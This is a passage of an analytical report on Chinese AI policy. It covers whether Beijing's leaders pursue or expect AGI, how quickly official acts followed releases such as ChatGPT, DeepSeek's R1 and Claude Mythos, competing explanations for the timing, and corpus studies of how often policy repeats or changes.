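Qian argued in 2026 that this reading is becoming harder to sustain, mainly because it is wrong about the laboratories. She finds that Z.ai and several state-backed institutes are also pursuing AGI, though many foreigners regarded DeepSeek as the only Chinese company doing so. Chinese scientists also often imagine a different route to AGI from the one American laboratories favor. The American laboratories hope that AI will soon write the code for better AI, which would then improve itself again, a process called recursive self-improvement. Many of the Chinese scientists Qian quotes think AI must also learn from the physical world.

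In their version, a model first learns from images and sound as well as text, then learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to an action. A robot carries out the action, and the result goes back into the model's training. Each cycle takes longer than editing code, so people who believe in this route tend to expect AGI later than the heads of American laboratories do. The route also suits a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and Qian suspects this is part of its appeal.

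Some Chinese laboratories are doing what Americans would call recursive self-improvement, but without using the term. In September 2025 the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported a system that had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Its researchers described the work in terms of agents and the targets of AI Plus. MiniMax said in February 2026 that AI was generating 80 per cent of its newly committed code.

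Both sides rely on counting mentions of AGI in official documents. If scientists can do AGI research under the heading of AI Plus, analysts who use this method will underestimate what China is doing. They may also misjudge the leaders, because an official who approves such a project may believe he is paying for better factory software. Chan, who describes AGI as a minority interest among Chinese developers, is therefore more convincing about policy than about the laboratories.

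Qian also thinks the scientists' ideas are reaching policymakers. The Five-Year Plan lists agents, robots, swarm intelligence and AI that handles several kinds of data, much as Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory had in describing the path to AGI. But swarm intelligence (群体智能) was already a heading in the 2017 plan, so the planners could have included it without Zhang's influence.

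Despite her criticism of the sceptics, Qian does not think the leadership is racing. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines being AGI-pilled as believing that AI able to surpass people at essentially all kinds of thinking is likely within years rather than decades. Qian notes that the Five-Year Plan's executive summary does not mention AGI, and she thinks the state supports robots mostly because China's workforce is shrinking.

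### What leaders know, want and expect

There is strong evidence that Chinese leaders know AI is advancing fast. Xi spoke of its rapid progress to the Politburo in April 2025 and of "explosive growth" four days later. CCTV News' *Promoting AI for the Positive, for Good and for Humanity* (2026) presented his July 2026 speech in Shanghai as a response to a new wave of rapidly advancing AI. The security minister named two American models that he considered signs of a new stage in hacking. Leaders have also met the people who build such models. Leaders could say and do all of this without following technical benchmarks or having a theory of where the progress leads.

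The evidence that Chinese leaders want AGI is moderate and depends on what the claim means. They clearly want broadly capable AI, since the Politburo endorsed general AI in 2023 and the Five-Year Plan calls for exploring ways to reach it. The state also funds scientists who openly aim for human-level AI. But leaders have set no target or deadline for AGI, although they have set both for AI adoption. Even those who want human-level AI may not want anything beyond it. An interview on superintelligence published by China Daily in February 2026 warned against an arms race and called for an international institution to keep AI safe.

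The evidence that Chinese leaders expect AGI soon is weak. No Chinese leader has publicly given a date for it. Of the scientists known to have addressed the leaders, Tan warned against expecting it quickly, Sun expected China to trail the United States for a long time, and Gao wrote of a distant future. Beijing's limits on imported chips also suggest that leaders do not expect AGI soon. The main exception is the *Qiushi* article of November 2026, which warns of a possible intelligence explosion, but its author gave no date and may not have been writing for the leadership.

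Leaders might expect AGI soon but keep quiet about it to avoid alarming Washington or their own public. Their views may also have changed since early 2025, when ChinaTalk staged its debate and sided with the sceptic. ChinaTalk said then that it might change its conclusion if the government or major investors radically centralized resources and changed their tone in public. By December 2026 the tone had changed somewhat, with Xi talking about loss of control and *Qiushi* about human survival. The government had also begun to plan much larger spending on computing, but for a national network rather than one central project.

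## How quickly policy followed each capability shift, and why

Leaders can react to a new model even if they don't expect AGI soon. Chinese officials took at least one notable step on AI within about six months of each of three releases, ChatGPT, DeepSeek's R1 and Claude Mythos. The table shows the number of days from each release to the actions most plausibly linked to it.

| Capability shift | Public acts by senior leaders | Days | Draft or binding rule | Days |
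|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | Politburo readout on general AI, 28 April 2023 | 149 | CAC's draft rules for generative AI, 11 April 2023 | 132 |
| R1, 20 January 2025 | Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs, 17 February 2025; Politburo study session, 25 April 2025 | 28; 95 | Labelling rules, mid-March 2025 | About 54 |
| Mythos, 7 April 2026 | Xi's Shanghai speech, 17 July 2026; Chen Yixin's article, 13 September 2026 | 101; 159 | Draft export controls, 16 October 2026 | 192 |

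Leaders seem to have responded fastest to R1, a Chinese success. Whether they responded more slowly to Mythos than to ChatGPT depends on whether ministers count as senior leaders. Chen is a minister and does not sit on the Politburo. If ministers count, the delay after ChatGPT falls to 86 days, because the science minister took questions about it on 24 February 2023. By that measure, leaders responded slightly more slowly to Mythos, because their first act after it was Xi's speech, 101 days later.

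If only responses by Politburo members count, China reacted faster to Mythos than to ChatGPT. The Politburo took 149 days to respond to ChatGPT. Xi discussed AI guardrails with Trump in May, less than eight weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. He later told the Shanghai conference that the world had entered "an unprecedented period of active innovation on AI technologies", though he named no model.

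The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. The study session came 95 days after the release of DeepSeek's R1, but 120 days after the release of V3. ChinaTalk suggests a much slower response, noting that the session took place about two and a half years after ChatGPT's release and that a similar time passed between AlphaGo's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol and the Politburo's first AI session in October 2018. ChinaTalk misdates that victory to November 2016. It was in March of that year, so the delays were about 31 months after AlphaGo's victory and 29 months after ChatGPT's release. Two cases can't establish a pattern, but the 2025 session could have been a late response to ChatGPT as well as a quick one to R1.

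The table pairs Mythos with the October draft because the draft's entries on malicious code and software flaws match what Mythos could do, but this choice of rule is also open to argument. The government tightened its rules on overseas deals involving Chinese technology in early June 2026, about two months after Mythos, though those rules fit the dispute over Meta's purchase of Manus better. MERICS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a web page with a timeline of Chinese AI policy, also lists guidelines on AI agents that the standards committee TC260 had issued by 1 July, but agents were already a concern before Mythos.

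### Why a short delay does not prove a cause

A short delay does not prove that one event caused another. Chen's article appeared on 13 September 2026, the day after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower AI development and continued limits on chip sales to China. But a minister's signed article on six kinds of risk takes longer than a day to write and approve. Chen did not mention Amodei's appeal, and The Business Times reported no sign that anyone had coordinated the timing.

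A few days before the essay, American security agencies had accused Chinese developers of "malicious" distillation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). The accusation could explain Chen's complaint that some countries use their lead in AI to hold others back, but Xi had made a similar complaint in July.

Martin reports that Chen's article named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. This is stronger evidence of a link to Mythos than the article's date. The link between R1 and Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs is weaker, because it rests on the meeting taking place 28 days after R1's release, and Xinhua's account of the meeting doesn't mention AI.

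Chinese officials can respond to foreigners within days when a statement is enough. KPBS reports that the *Global Times* attacked Amodei's essay one day after he published it and that the foreign ministry criticized it the next day. Rules take longer because ministries have to agree on a text. China Daily acknowledged in the subheading of its report on Chen's article that technological advances were outpacing existing laws.

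A policy statement can also follow a model release closely by chance, because Chinese leaders or regulators have regular occasions to mention AI. Each year these include the opening of the legislature in early March, the Politburo's economic meeting in late April, the World AI Conference in July, cybersecurity week in September and the party's economic conference in December. A model released on a random day would come about 38 days before the next of these events on average, and never much more than three months before. The Politburo's statement on general AI, Xi's Shanghai speech and Chen's article all came on or next to one of these dates.

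The calendar explains when officials acted better than it explains what they acted on. The Politburo meets roughly once a month, so it could have endorsed general AI at several meetings before April 2023. Xi's meeting with entrepreneurs and the draft export controls were not tied to any of the five events. Someone chose the timing of both, but the dates don't show why they chose it.

### GPT-4, Sora and o1

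ChatGPT, R1 and Mythos stand out partly because policy followed them. A fairer test also includes famous releases that analysts rarely connect with Chinese policy. OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one behind the original ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. It presented Sora, which makes videos from written descriptions, on 15 February 2024, and previewed its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024.

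The MERICS timeline ties no official Chinese act to any of the three. This is only weak evidence that officials ignored them, because the timeline is selective and omits the Politburo's April 2023 statement and the first AI Safety Governance Framework.

GPT-4 came out 28 days before the CAC's draft rules and 45 days before the Politburo's statement, so it may have added urgency to work that ChatGPT had started. Nothing in either text distinguishes the effect of GPT-4 from that of ChatGPT.

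A short delay can be misleading. Premier Li Qiang announced AI Plus 19 days after OpenAI presented Sora, a shorter delay than any in the table, but Sora probably had nothing to do with it. The premier's staff discuss the draft work report with outside experts in January, and AI Plus was about spreading AI through the economy. Sun Ninghui warned lawmakers about forged videos in April, but such forgeries had worried regulators since 2019. The clearest response came from outside the government, when Tsinghua University and the company ShengShu unveiled a rival video generator, Vidu, that same month.

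o1 is stronger evidence against the view that policy simply reacted to new models. TC260 published its first safety framework three days before the o1 preview, so the framework can't have been a response to it. Chinese companies made state-backed safety commitments in December, but these resembled promises that companies elsewhere had made in Seoul in May, before o1 existed.

R1 roughly matched o1 four months after o1's preview. City governments then rushed to install it, and officials began screening DeepSeek's investors. The technical advance was largely the same as o1's, but a Chinese company had made it and Chinese offices could download the model. Officials seem to react more to what a model means for China's position, or to whether they can use it, than to what it can do. Mythos fits this pattern because it was both a possible threat and a tool that China couldn't get.

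### Loosening when behind, tightening when strong

Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan offer a broader explanation of this kind in a 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment. They argue that when Chinese leaders feel technologically vulnerable, they loosen control and use technology to promote growth. When leaders feel strong, they tighten control, especially over ideology. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods:

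| Period | View of Chinese AI | Economy | Policy | Main agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go-Go", 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5 per cent a year | Heavy investment, little regulation | Science ministry |
| "Crackdown", 2020 to late 2022 | Confident, above all in facial recognition | Growth of 2.3 per cent in 2020 and 8.4 per cent in 2021 | Rules on algorithms and deepfakes, penalties for technology companies | CAC |
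| "Catch-Up", late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1 per cent in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules for generative AI, postponed AI law | CAC and NDRC |
| "Crossroads", from early 2025 | Confident again, after R1 | Weak, with little private investment in AI | Rapid adoption, labelling rules, controls on DeepSeek | Undecided |

In Singer and Sheehan's account, confidence and growth rose and fell together until 2025. This made it easy to tighten policy when the economy was strong and companies were succeeding, and to loosen it when the economy was weak and companies lagged. After R1, confidence and growth diverged for the first time since 2017, with China's models looking strong while the economy stayed weak. They said it was not yet clear which would matter more.

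The theory fits the earlier periods less closely than they suggest. In the first period, growth was healthy, Chinese companies were still catching up, and the government regulated little. The second period began in 2020, the year of the first pandemic lockdowns, but the economy was already recovering when officials stopped Ant Group's stock market listing that November. Policy in both periods fits the part of the theory about confidence, which may therefore be more important than the part about growth.

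The theory explains fairly well why regulators softened the draft rules in 2023. It fits the CAC's strict first draft less well, though Singer and Sheehan explain that regulators began with their usual methods before scholars and companies pushed back. A change in confidence may therefore take months to affect a rule.

The evidence from 2025 is mixed. Officials adopted the labelling rules and restricted some researchers' travel. The CAC also planned digital identity cards for internet users, which would give companies less personal data and the state more. But the government also encouraged hospitals, factories and offices to use AI, and still didn't pass a general AI law. Singer and Sheehan expected the two pressures to conflict, so almost any mixture of support and control would fit their account of this period.

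Mythos is a harder test of the theory. If it made leaders feel behind, the theory predicts that they would ease the burden on Chinese companies. Instead, officials discussed limiting foreign access to Chinese models and then drafted export controls. This could still fit the theory if Kimi K3 and other Chinese models had made leaders feel strong. But outsiders can't observe the leaders' confidence directly, and inferring it from the new controls would assume that the theory is correct.

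The export controls drafted in 2026 would keep technology from foreigners, whereas in 2021 and 2022 the CAC mostly regulated what Chinese people saw and what companies could do to them. A government might want such controls because it feels threatened or because it has technology worth guarding. At home, the CAC was approving generative AI services faster than in 2024, which doesn't look like the crackdown of 2020 to 2022.

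### Other explanations for the timing

The economy is the strongest rival explanation for the policy changes of 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT during protests against China's strict pandemic lockdowns. Chang, Ang and Sun (2026), in *Dual-Axis Policy Entailment*, note that officials justified the restrictions as epidemic control, then cited economic growth and social stability when they lifted them in late 2022. The government was therefore turning towards growth in the same weeks that ChatGPT became famous.

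According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NDRC also promoted a procedure in which officials assess how new regulations would affect the economy, including business confidence. The procedure covered more than AI, so the NDRC might have pressed for gentler AI rules even if Chinese chatbots had been the best in the world. But economic weakness doesn't explain why the Politburo singled out general AI, and it gives officials little reason to restrict exports.

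Some later policy responds to AI's economic effects without depending on any one release. zh-ai-community's *China AI Policy*, an index of 40 official documents, includes opinions from the State Council's General Office on adapting to AI and protecting employment. The office issued them on 23 October 2026, a week after the draft export controls and 199 days after Mythos, but concern about jobs is a much more likely reason for them than a model that finds software flaws.

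American export controls explain much of the content of China's policy. MERICS describes Xi's April 2025 call for independent hardware and software as a response to controls by the United States and its allies. The United States had added new controls in December 2024, the month before R1's release. China had wanted its own high-end chips since at least 2017, so the controls made an existing aim more urgent.

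American actions may also explain part of the reaction to Mythos. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued that cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's latest models in June would draw attention to China's open-source alternatives. If Lo was right, the ban raised the value of Chinese models abroad just as Beijing was considering whether to restrict them. The September accusations about distillation can't have prompted Beijing to consider restrictions, because officials were already discussing limits with companies by early July.

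Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told The Business Times that the concern about Anthropic was part of a wider worry that American AI companies can collect customers' data and share it with their government or military. On this view, Mythos increased a suspicion that would have existed anyway.

The planning calendar can delay a policy for years. The Central Committee called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024, but the legislature was not due to approve the next Five-Year Plan until 2026. AI safety first appeared in a Five-Year Plan that March, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). If Anthropic had announced Mythos two months earlier, observers could easily have thought it prompted the new passage.

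Competition between agencies helps explain who acts first. The CAC, for example, drafted rules for generative AI before the Politburo mentioned the subject. A new technology gives each agency a chance to claim authority over it, as the commerce and state security ministries both did in 2026. But agencies compete all the time, so their rivalry can't explain why several turned to the same subject in one summer.

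These explanations are partly compatible. A new model can put a subject on the agenda, while the state of the economy affects how much officials ask of companies. The effect of American restrictions is the hardest to separate from that of the models, since US officials often impose them over concerns that Chinese officials share. The June order covered a newer version of Mythos, so any response to the order was also indirectly a response to what the model could do.

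### How much policy changes and how much repeats

Case studies tend to pick out moments of change, but researchers have recently used large collections of Chinese documents to estimate how much policy continues. Chang and colleagues compared pairs of policy paragraphs and asked whether the later one dealt with the same policy as the earlier one and, if so, whether it continued, broadened, narrowed or reversed that policy.

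Experts labelled 1,000 pairs from all fields of policy, and the researchers trained a Chinese open-weight model on the labels. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the trained model scored 0.524 against the experts' labels. Two human experts scored 0.527 against each other. The researchers then applied the model to AI policy between 1980 and 2024, and got these results for the years under Xi:

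| What the later paragraph did | Pairs | Share of related pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Continued the policy | 3,109 | 71 per cent |
| Broadened it | 1,147 | 26 per cent |
| Narrowed it | 86 | 2 per cent |
| Reversed it | 18 | 0.4 per cent |
| Dealt with a different policy | 60,951 | Not applicable |

Most related paragraphs therefore repeated existing policy, and reversals were very rare. Change was more common at higher levels of government. Among all pairs, including unrelated ones, the later paragraph changed the earlier policy in 9.7 per cent of national cases, 7.6 per cent of ministerial cases and 1.6 per cent of provincial cases. Provinces also differed widely, from 15.5 per cent in Anhui to 0.5 per cent in Jilin. Central policy looks much less static when unrelated pairs are excluded, because about half of the related central pairs broadened a policy, compared with under a quarter of the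 provincial ones.

Chang and colleagues conclude that Chinese AI policy has not steadily tightened, contrary to what Western media often suggest, but their categories don't fully support this. "Broadened" can mean a bigger subsidy programme, more obligations or stricter requirements, while "narrowed" includes relaxing a company's duties. A new content rule could therefore count as broadening and a softer one as narrowing, so the totals can't test Singer and Sheehan's theory.

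The labels are also uncertain. When two experts both thought a later paragraph continued, broadened or narrowed an earlier one, they agreed on which of the three it did in only 7 of 20 cases. The researchers chose pairs of paragraphs that were likely to be related, so the percentages don't describe all Chinese AI policy. The data end in 2024, before R1 and Mythos, and the researchers did not measure whether changes became more frequent after a model release.

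*Laboratories of Autocracy* (Luo, Wang and Yang, 2026) helps explain the repetition in the provinces. It traces the spread of 115,679 policies through 3.7 million documents from 2004 to 2020 and finds that policymaking has become much more centralized since 2013. Local officials once advanced by inventing policies, but are now rewarded for strictly enforcing central ones. The study covers policy in all areas, and its data end before ChatGPT's release. If the incentives haven't changed, one sentence from the Politburo can produce hundreds of local documents, and counting them would exaggerate how much the government's position had changed.

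*Structural consistency in AI governance* (Zhang, Zhang and Wang, 2026), a smaller study that looks only at central AI policy, examined 54 policies from 2016 to 2025 and scored five of them in detail on nine main indicators and 43 more specific ones. According to a summary of the paper, it recommends stronger medium- and long-term planning and better coordination between levels of government. Weak long-term planning would leave more room for improvised reactions. But the researchers scored how completely each policy was designed, not how it differed from the one before, so their results don't show that officials were reacting to anything.

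Officials now also seem to write some of their documents with AI. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran a commercial detector on more than 3,000 Chinese and American government documents. It flagged an average of 13 per cent of the text in CAC documents from early 2026 and 11 per cent in those from the science ministry, compared with almost none in 2021. Some of the people who draft AI policy may therefore learn what language models can do from daily use, rather than from a famous release or a minister's speech. The figures are weak evidence about senior leaders, who don't write routine documents, and few outsiders have tested how well the detector works in Chinese.
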